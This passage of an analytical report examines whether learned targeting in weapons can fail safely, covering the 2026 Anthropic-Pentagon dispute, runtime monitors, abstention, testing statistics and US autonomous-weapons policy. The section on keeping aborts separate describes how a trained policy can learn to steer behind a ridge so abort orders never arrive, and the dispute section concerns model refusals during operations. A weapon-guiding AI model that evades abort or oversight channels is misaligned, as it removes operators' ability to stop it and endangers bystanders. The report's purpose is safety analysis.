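Matviyuk's estimate is the most credible claim in the table, because a company that sells drones has little reason to understate what they can do. But it measures only how many targets the software misses, not how often the software locks on to something that isn't a target, which matters more to bystanders.

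Software that follows a target chosen by a person is useful when jamming or a hill cuts the radio link near the end of a flight. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a selected target after losing contact, although operators mostly flew them until the final dive. While the target stays in view, the software only has to keep following it. If smoke or trees hide the target and the software loses its lock, finding it again is harder and much closer to selecting a target.

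Neither account describes what the drones do at that point, but Matviyuk's estimate suggests a reason for caution. Camouflage hides the target but leaves the civilian vehicles around it visible. Suppose a drone loses its lock 100 times, each time with one camouflaged military truck and one uncovered civilian truck nearby. If the software finds the military truck 45 times, the civilian truck is the only candidate in the other 55 cases. If the software mistakes it for the target in 10% of those cases, the drone attacks the wrong truck five or six times, or about once in every nine attacks.

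A rule that allows a new search only for a second or two, and only close to where the target disappeared, would prevent many of these mistakes, but the drone would also lose some valid targets. If the link still works, the operator can decide instead, but the software is most useful when the link has failed.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether an operator was involved. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts therefore called the drone fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes.

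### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, publicly disputed the reliability of learned models. Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most target classifiers are much smaller and do one job, so evidence about one kind of model may not apply to the other.

The US military was using Claude in classified work. According to Air Force Times, Maven used it to help rank targets in the war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said people made the final decisions. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

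Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that they needed guardrails that did not yet exist and that current models could endanger both soldiers and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

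The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that the acceptable level of autonomy should depend on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. A person might not be able to identify the missile in time, and an autonomous interception in space would put few bystanders at risk. He gave a similar example of a laser that defends sleeping soldiers against drones.

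Michael's examples are good because the target is attacking and there are few civilian objects to confuse it with. They still require an accurate classifier. Pirate Wires quoted him suggesting that AI might distinguish a real missile from a decoy, and a mistake there could let a warhead through. We can also learn little from his examples about weapons that search for vehicles in a town.

Michael says Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for missile defence and for a drone swarm. He rejected that approach because he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks. If he is right about the exceptions, the two sides disagreed less about missile defence than about who should decide future cases.

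The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models, and that this was why the Pentagon wasn't using them to power autonomous weapons. He criticised the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" as vague.

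Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Marcus reprinted his view in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to generative AI in targeting even when a person makes the decision. She says its accuracy is often around 50%, but any such figure depends heavily on the task.

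Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's reported remarks include error rates for Claude in a weapon. Expert opinion seems to favour Anthropic on the technical question as it stood in early 2026. Models have been improving quickly, so applying that judgment to later models would require new tests.

### What counts as reliable

Anthropic also worried mainly that a weapon would attack the wrong target, a failure of "never", while the Pentagon worried mainly that the model would stop working when troops needed it, a failure of "always". Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael's concern grew after the American raid on Venezuela in January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation.

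A language model used for targeting can refuse to identify an object, a kind of partial failure that fixed-function guidance, such as a heat seeker, doesn't have. If the model refuses before launch, the weapon can stay inert, but if it refuses after launch, the missile needs another way to steer to a safe area. The designer therefore has to treat refusal like any other loss of function and specify a safe state for it at every step.

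Michael's remedy was to bring in several AI companies on the same terms, for redundancy. This should work fairly well against refusals and outages, since different companies are unlikely to cause them at the same time. It should work less well against misidentification, because the companies' models may have learned from much of the same material and share some errors. Having a backup model answer when the first one refuses could also be unsafe, since the refusal may have been correct.

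After the talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which rested on a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

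Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at a government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Two of the three judges held that the risk did not have to come from bad intentions under FASCSA; the third disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

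The court was therefore deciding whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal, and its ruling is not evidence that Claude can identify targets accurately. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

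## Can learned targeting be made to fail safely, and how could that be shown?

Nobody can list every picture that an image classifier will get wrong, so engineers mostly try to limit the harm a wrong answer can do. The usual proposal is to put the trained model under a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately tested component that checks the model as it runs and can override it. The "deterministic checkpoint" in the Pentagon's unmanned-systems guide is one version. A monitor can keep the eight-step missile inside an approved area whatever errors its classifier makes, but it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor within that area.

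### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety (a trained model can fill this role)
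- a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the monitor and the backup as the parts that engineers certify in advance. While the system runs, the monitor repeats a short cycle, typically many times a second:

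1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a turn to the left.
2. The monitor works out where that action would take the system.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the action and gives control to the backup.
5. Once the system is safe and stable, the monitor may give control back.

The third step is the hard one to design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. A monitor that waits until the system breaks a rule therefore acts too late, so the decision to switch has to depend on what the backup can still do.

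The fifth step is optional. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup keeps control permanently after a switch, and propose a way to hand it back. Permanent backup control suits a missile, whose flight lasts only minutes, but would be wasteful on a patrol boat meant to stay at sea for a month.

Because the monitor checks only proposed actions, it works the same way whatever produces them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the complex controller. Developers could therefore retrain a missile's classifier every month without rechecking the missile's area limit. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly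 notes that the monitor restricts what the learned part may do but does not make that part verifiable.

### Aircraft that avoid the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 hard over Arizona. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

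Auto GCAS fits the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the complex controller and the roll and pull-up as the backup. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system and may have counted generously, but even half as many saves would be strong evidence that it works. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 pilot flies into the ground is weaker, because it is an estimate of capability and not a record.

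A monitor that interferes too often is also dangerous, since an unwanted pull-up in a dogfight could get a pilot killed. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary.

This is the best available evidence for runtime monitors, but that monitor watches a human pilot. Evidence for learned controllers comes mostly from simulations. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) put neural networks in control of groups of simulated F-16s. The architecture prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. It also checks the backup controller's plan during operation, so engineers don't have to verify that controller beforehand.

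Monitoring is easier in both cases because distance to the ground and distance between aircraft are measurable, and moving away from the obstacle is nearly always safe.

### Limits on the eight-step missile

Several limits on a missile can be measured in the same way. In this sketch, the backup switches off the seeker, keeps the warhead unarmed and flies the missile to a preset crash point.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | What happens at the limit |
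|---|---|---|
| Area | The missile's position and heading | The backup takes over while the missile can still turn inside the area |
| Time | Seconds since launch, or since the last confirmation | The backup takes over |
| Speed | The missile's speed | The backup takes over earlier, because a faster missile needs more room to turn |
| Attempts | The number of searches already started | The monitor blocks another search |

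Suppose the missile flies at 300 metres per second straight towards the edge of its area, and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 100 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/*a*, or 900 metres, to turn without crossing the edge. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the missile travels another 150 metres, so the switch to the backup has to begin at least 1,050 metres from the edge. At 600 metres per second, that distance is 3,900 metres. In an area 5 km across, the switch would have to begin within 1,100 metres of the faster missile entering.

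Testers can check these numbers with arithmetic and a few test flights, without images of targets. They also have to check where the monitor gets its information. If the monitor and the trained model share a navigation unit, one fault can send the missile out of its area while the monitor registers it as inside. If the monitor loses the missile's position altogether, it should treat the missile as close to the edge of its area.

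The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists drawbacks of monitors: added complexity, extra computing and more verification work. It describes defining the safety boundary as a significant challenge. Defining it is hard even for movement, and much harder for targets.

### Where the method stops

No instrument measures whether an object is a lawful target. A civilian's tractor and one that soldiers are using to tow a gun can look nearly identical from above. If engineers use a second trained model as the monitor to judge the target, they have to prove that model is reliable, which is the same problem they had with the first.

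Fixed limits can still rule out many wrong targets indirectly. A ship's monitor that allows shots only at objects flying low, fast and straight at the ship, as in the earlier self-defence rule, will protect most civilian traffic, though a low, fast friendly jet could still pass the test. Similar rules exclude very few wrong targets on a road, because trucks, buses and armoured vehicles move at similar speeds in the same places. Runtime monitors are therefore more useful for a ship's missile defence than for a drone that hunts vehicles.

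The backup is also harder to choose. An F-16 can nearly always pull up, but a ship under attack can't always safely hold fire, so even a perfect monitor might have no safe action to switch to.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests a way to extend the method. Besides watching the system's state, the monitor could check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training examples, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the model's answer. In either case, a less capable but more dependable model would take over.

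Such checks would help, but they rely on statistics instead of fixed limits, and a monitor that uses them is no longer simple. The guidebook therefore requires testers to verify that the monitor can detect in real time when the model is dependable, that switching is quick and reliable, and that the alternative performs adequately when the monitor switches to it. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that arises only when the parts interact.

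### Letting the model decline

The simplest statistical check is abstention, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. This table shows an invented classifier applied to 1,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Vehicles it labels | Wrong labels | Error rate among its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
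| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Raising the threshold makes the remaining labels more reliable, but each improvement reduces coverage further. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 removes 8 wrong labels and 292 correct ones. An operator also has to handle the vehicles that the model leaves unlabeled, which would take 83 minutes at a threshold of 0.95 if each vehicle took 10 seconds.

Abstention can work well on ordinary photographs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method guaranteed an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, while answering almost 60% of the time. That result counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, which is far too lenient for a weapon. The guarantee also holds only if new pictures come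 from the same source as the test pictures, and an enemy can break that condition by repainting vehicles.

Declining more often can make a model less accurate on some kinds of object when it does answer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that declining more often raised average accuracy but could lower accuracy for groups on which a model already did badly. If the model is confidently wrong about one type of ambulance, a high confidence threshold removes its low-confidence correct answers and keeps its high-confidence mistakes. Testers therefore need to measure the error rate separately for each kind of object the weapon must never attack.

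Language models also have difficulty abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer and found that training models to reason step by step made them on average 24% worse at declining to answer. Such questions are very different from pictures of vehicles, and newer models may do better, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will also abstain when it should.

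Abstention is more wasteful after launch than before it, because the missile then has to go to its crash point. The designer should count each of these flights as a lost missile when choosing the abstention threshold.

### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

A low score can also indicate that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that correctly labelled pictures tend to get higher scores than mislabelled or unfamiliar ones, so a simple threshold catches some of both. But it misses the unfamiliar pictures that get high scores, which are the dangerous ones for a weapon.

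A more direct method is to train a separate model to estimate how probable a picture is, given the training data, and reject improbable ones. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, their models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles. Researchers have since developed better detectors, but the result shows that a method that seems sensible can fail badly on a case any person would find easy.

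Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 10 of 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, it will flag 9 of those and about 50 familiar ones. More than four in five alarms are false, and a crew might start ignoring them.

The detector also helps only with objects that differ noticeably from the training data. A tractor with a loader arm may resemble the tanks in that data so closely that the detector does not flag it.

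Unfamiliar conditions are easier to detect from a whole set of pictures than from one. The Department of Defense describes comparing recent inputs with the training data to find drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. After the first snow, thousands of pictures will differ from the summer ones in the same way, even if no single picture is unusual enough to reject. Commanders could then suspend autonomous targeting before the next mission.

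### Sensors that work differently

Requiring agreement between different types of sensors should reduce shared mistakes. A camera may mistake a loader arm for a gun barrel, but that resemblance should not affect a radar that measures the vehicle's size and movement. Adding a sensor that works on different physics is therefore better than adding a second camera. As with interlocks in series, if every sensor has to agree, the weapon will also miss more real targets.

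Building two systems separately doesn't make their errors independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together much more often than independent errors would predict, partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult. Classifiers developed by separate teams for a camera and a radar may similarly both fail on a half-hidden vehicle.

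The software that combines sensor data can also fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. The car had enough data to slow down, but its software had no suitable response to the uncertainty. A weapon needs a fixed response for that case, such as holding fire when the label changes more than once in a few seconds.

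### Keeping the abort separate from the trained policy

Developers could try to train a weapon to obey abort orders, rather than rely on separate software to enforce them. This is risky in reinforcement learning, where a training program scores many attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the policy.

Suppose a simulator awards 1 point for a hit and nothing for a miss or an aborted flight. The missile can fly over open ground or behind a ridge. Over open ground, simulated operators abort 10% of flights and 80% of the rest hit, for an average score of 0.72. Behind the ridge, abort orders don't get through and 75% of flights hit, for an average of 0.75. Training will favour the ridge, although the open route is more accurate and lets operators stop the missile. This can happen without any explicit rule against aborts,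 because aborted flights lower the average score.

Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). One of their examples is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. Whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it in, so the robot gets less reward for outdoor work and may learn to stay inside. Roughly, a system is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

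Whether that happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning values an action as if the best available action will follow, even when an interruption forced a different one, so interruptions don't lower the action's value in the long run. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions affect what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes this. In the missile example, a safely interruptible method would value the open route at 0.80 and choose it.

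The assumptions fit a weapon poorly:

- The result concerns the long run, after the system has tried its options again and again. A simulator can provide that, but a missile flies once.
- During learning, some interruptions have to be left out so that the system can discover what would have happened without them. That is acceptable in a simulator but not over a town.
- The theory covers what the system learns from interruptions. It doesn't ensure that an abort order arrives, or that the missile then comes down somewhere empty.

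It is safer to send the abort order to fixed software that can disconnect the learned policy from the steering and the warhead, because the policy then can't override an order that reaches the missile. The policy could still steer the missile behind a ridge that blocks the signal, so the software also needs to limit how long the missile may fly without contact. Rewarding the policy in training for aborting correctly would help too, but developers would have to set the reward correctly, and the fixed software works even if they don't.

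### What a run of successes proves

Even a good design needs evidence that it fails safely. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1%, and testing a fuze's one-in-a-million limit would take about three million trials.

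One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. If developers then fix the fault, they can't count the other 298 trials as evidence for the new version, because those trials tested the old one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Weapon developers have fewer opportunities to test, since each live test of a missile destroys it.

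The trials also have to be independent. If testers take 300 pictures during 10 flights, and a given vehicle fools the classifier throughout a flight or not at all, they have only 10 independent trials. Ten successes in 10 trials support the claim that the failure rate is at most 26%. Even a large number of summer trials provides almost no evidence about performance in snow.

A monitor can reduce the number of trials needed, but only for the dangers it covers. Suppose it independently blocks 999 in 1,000 attempts to fly outside the permitted area. If the trained model makes such an attempt at most once in 1,000 flights, the missile will leave the area at most once in a million flights. Showing that the model stays within its limit takes 3,000 trials, instead of the three million needed without the monitor. The monitor doesn't block attacks on tractors inside the area, so showing that the classifier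 makes such attacks rarely enough still takes the full number of trials.

### Breaking things on purpose

Rare faults would take too long to occur naturally, so testers cause them deliberately and check how the system responds, a method called fault injection. The Department of Defense recommends equipment that lets testers change sensor readings, insert software faults and override control software. It cautions that such tests may not capture the complexity of real conditions.

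An especially useful test of the eight-step missile would replace the classifier with a program that returns "tank, 0.99" for every picture. If the monitor still keeps the missile within its limits, those limits don't depend on the classifier. Testers could also freeze the camera picture, cut the link halfway through an abort order, or restart the launcher's computer after the missile's battery has started.

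They should test the monitor's decisions in the same way. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel, of a US Army aviation and missile safety office, recommends a method of hazard analysis that considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the switch to the backup, they are:

1. The monitor doesn't switch when the missile is about to leave its area.
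2. It switches when nothing is wrong, and the ship loses a shot it needed.
3. It switches after the crash point is out of reach.
4. It gives control back to the model too soon.

Only some of these failures require a broken part. Even when every component works as designed, a monitor can switch too late because an engineer assumed a lower speed.

Fault injection is much cheaper than waiting for failures, but no team can test every combination of faults. With 50 possible faults, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 combinations of three, and each can occur at any step of the engagement. Testers therefore have to select a subset, which can include only faults that somebody has thought of.

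### Simulated flights

Simulation can provide millions of trials, including ones that would be too dangerous to fly. The Department of Defense considers it necessary because live testing alone can't cover enough cases. The department also warns that a simulation can leave out features of the real world or get the timing of sensor data wrong. Learned models are particularly sensitive to these errors, since they can react to details in an image that people don't notice.

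When the trials are simulated, the 3/*n* rule limits only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose a missile completes three million simulated flights without a failure. If 1 real flight in 100 includes something the simulator lacks, such as salt on the camera window, and the model fails in half of those, its real failure rate is 1 in 200. More simulated flights would not reveal these failures.

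Testers can compare simulated flights with real ones, but only in the conditions the real flights covered. For a heavy bomb falling through calm air, results from 3,000 and 5,000 metres are a good guide to results from 4,000. According to the guidebook, learned models often don't behave so smoothly. A small change in a picture can reverse a model's answer, so standard test plans, which try selected conditions and fill in the gaps between them, tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

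The guidebook therefore calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use search programs that choose each test based on the last result, closing in on conditions where the model fails. Because these programs select for failures, their results don't show how common failure is, so a weapon also needs tests of average performance.

Testers also have to check what the developers reward in training. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical detector whose maker earns more for catching attacks. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily. The detector may raise so many false alarms that it is useless, and in a weapon, false alarms can lead to wrongful attacks.

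According to the department's February 2025 guidebook, it had no published procedures or standards at the time for approving machine learning models the way it approves simulations. Frequent retraining makes approval harder because someone has to judge which revised models need validating again.

### Is retraining a material change?

A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 makes that judgment more urgent. The memo is meant to speed the delivery of counter-drone systems to American bases, and it requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the military services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and intended use unless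 a material change creates a new risk.

The memo applies only to counter-drone systems and does not change the rules for using them. The department issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The changes that Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes concern legal staff and the handling of legal reviews, so the safety provision apparently still stands.

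The announcement does not define a material change. Retraining alters the numbers that determine what a classifier recognises, so a retrained model is arguably a new configuration, to which the ban on repeat reviews wouldn't apply. But an official could count the configuration as unchanged if the hardware, program code and intended use are the same. Someone seeking another review would then have to show that retraining had created a new risk, which is hard to do without the tests that the review would require.

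The case for fast approval is serious. Drone makers change their designs often, and a classifier that has never seen the latest type may miss it. Repeating a review of an unchanged launcher because another service wants to use it does not make anyone safer. The memo also allows temporary approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk, so soldiers can use a system while officials finish the paperwork. Jin and Kapusta, writing in 2025 about approving military AI, also wanted a framework for fielding systems quickly without overlooking critical risks.

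Retraining can introduce dangerous errors even when it reduces the total number of errors, which is the case for reviewing it. A system that learns to recognise a new drone, for example, may start to mistake a light aircraft for one. Mutuel listed the criteria for software changes among the safety rules that need adapting for AI, and thought that current safety requirements in general probably don't fit AI systems.

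How thoroughly to check an update depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In an example with invented figures, 100 hostile drones approach a group of bases each month. The current model misses 20 of them, and a retrained one would miss 10. However, 1 update in 20 contains an error that would make the system attack four friendly or civilian aircraft before anyone corrected it. A three-day test catches three-quarters of these errors, and a month-long review catches them all.

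| Check before use | Extra drones missed while waiting | Aircraft wrongly attacked, on average per update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three-day test | 1 | 0.05 |
| One-month review | 10 | 0 |

The three-day test is better than no check if a wrongful attack on an aircraft is more than about 7 times as bad as missing a drone, which is surely true wherever people are flying. The month-long review is better than the three-day test only if the wrongful attack is more than 180 times as bad. That may be true near an airport and false at a remote base under daily attack.

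A workable rule would therefore treat every retraining as a change that needs testing, and reserve a full review for larger ones.

| What changed | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but another service wants to use the same system in the same way | Accept the earlier review |
| The model, retrained on more examples of the same objects | Compare it with the old version on a fixed set of pictures, and look at every new error involving a protected object |
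| The model, retrained to recognise a new type of target | The same comparison, plus new trials with that target and anything that resembles it |
| The sensor, the monitor's limits, or what the system may do without an operator | Full safety review |

Developers could run the comparison automatically within hours if they had kept the old model and a set of pictures that neither version was trained on. They would have to replace the pictures from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on them has an effect similar to training on them.

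The memo's incentives favour skipping such checks when the rule is unclear. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester alerts the secretary's office. The announcement sets no such requirement to explain approvals. A one-page record of what changed in each update, what the developers tested and which new errors they found would take little time to write and would give investigators a starting point if the system later shot at the wrong aircraft.

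## What do military policy and international law require?

The US rule that comes closest to governing an incomplete engagement is a clause in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Because it is department policy rather than a statute, the department can change it without congressional approval.

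### Stop or ask

To comply with the clause, the eight-step missile and its launcher have to store the limits, detect when they can't meet them, and be able to stop the attack or contact an operator. Suppose an operator has approved attacks until 12:10, each flight takes 40 seconds, and the first missile's motor fails to ignite at 12:09. A second missile has to launch by 12:09:20 to finish in time. After that, the launcher has to stop the attack or contact the operator, and if the link to the operator is down, it can only stop.

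The directive leaves open what stopping means, so the designer has to specify a safe state for each step.

A missed limit triggers the clause, but a fault alone does not. For example, the clause has no effect if the classifier labels a tractor "tank" and the missile reaches the tractor on time and inside the approved area.

The clause is older than the 2023 edition, but its wording has changed, as have the rules around it.

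| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Time | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Assurance | Testing and training "will ensure" this | Testing and training give "sufficient confidence" |
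| Lost link | An explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

For partial failures, the change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most. A weapon that requests input and receives no reply has sought input but has not obtained it. The old wording arguably meant the same thing, but the new wording makes it harder for a designer to treat the lack of a reply as permission.

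Before formal development of a new autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must verify that it meets the requirement to stop or request operator input. Their checklist for fielding omits this requirement, although it covers test results, training and safety measures. A finished weapon could therefore pass its last senior review without anyone at that level specifically confirming that it meets the requirement.

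### After the link is lost

The ban mentioned earlier on selecting new targets after losing the link comes from the 2012 edition. The Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the link was degraded or lost, the weapon would not engage a target unless an authorised operator had selected it. The 2023 edition dropped the sentence.

The practical change is probably smaller than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon is still, by definition, intended to engage only what an operator selected. If designers let it pick its own targets when the link fails, it has an autonomous mode and loses its exemption from senior review. The 2012 edition also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside the standard rules. But the old sentence gave engineers a simple test. They could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked any target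 the operator hadn't selected.

A weapon that loses its communications link may carry on if it can still finish the engagement within its limits, even though the department lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. The clause requiring it to stop or ask the operator applies only if it cannot. A commander who wants the weapon to stop when it loses contact must therefore include continued contact among those limits.

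### Being able to switch it off

The Department of Defense requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to give trained operators feedback on its status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. For AI, it also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A missile with an image classifier must therefore meet a stricter rule than one with a simple heat seeker.

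Neither provision mentions an abort link or specifies how quickly deactivation has to work. A switch on the launcher might satisfy the interface rule without affecting a missile that has already left. An operator-supervised weapon needs more than this, because by definition an operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The rule for AI helps only if somebody notices the unintended behaviour, which can go unnoticed when the system assigns a wrong label with high confidence.

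### Which weapons skip senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
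- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions from senior review cover only "materiel" targets, which excludes attacks aimed at people, but crewed aircraft still count as materiel. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires at missiles and aircraft, under supervision, to defend against sudden attacks. A new system of that kind would apparently be exempt, although Patriots killed three aircrew by mistake in 2003.

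There is a good case for the exemption because such attacks can be too fast for people to handle. But the long record of these weapons comes mostly from systems that use written target criteria, and the exemption applies equally to a weapon that uses a trained model.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the stop-or-ask clause and go through testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver provision does not cover the stop-or-ask clause.

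An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Routine retraining probably would not require one. The department does require tests to check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features". Before fielding a weapon, officials must see a plan for monitoring it.

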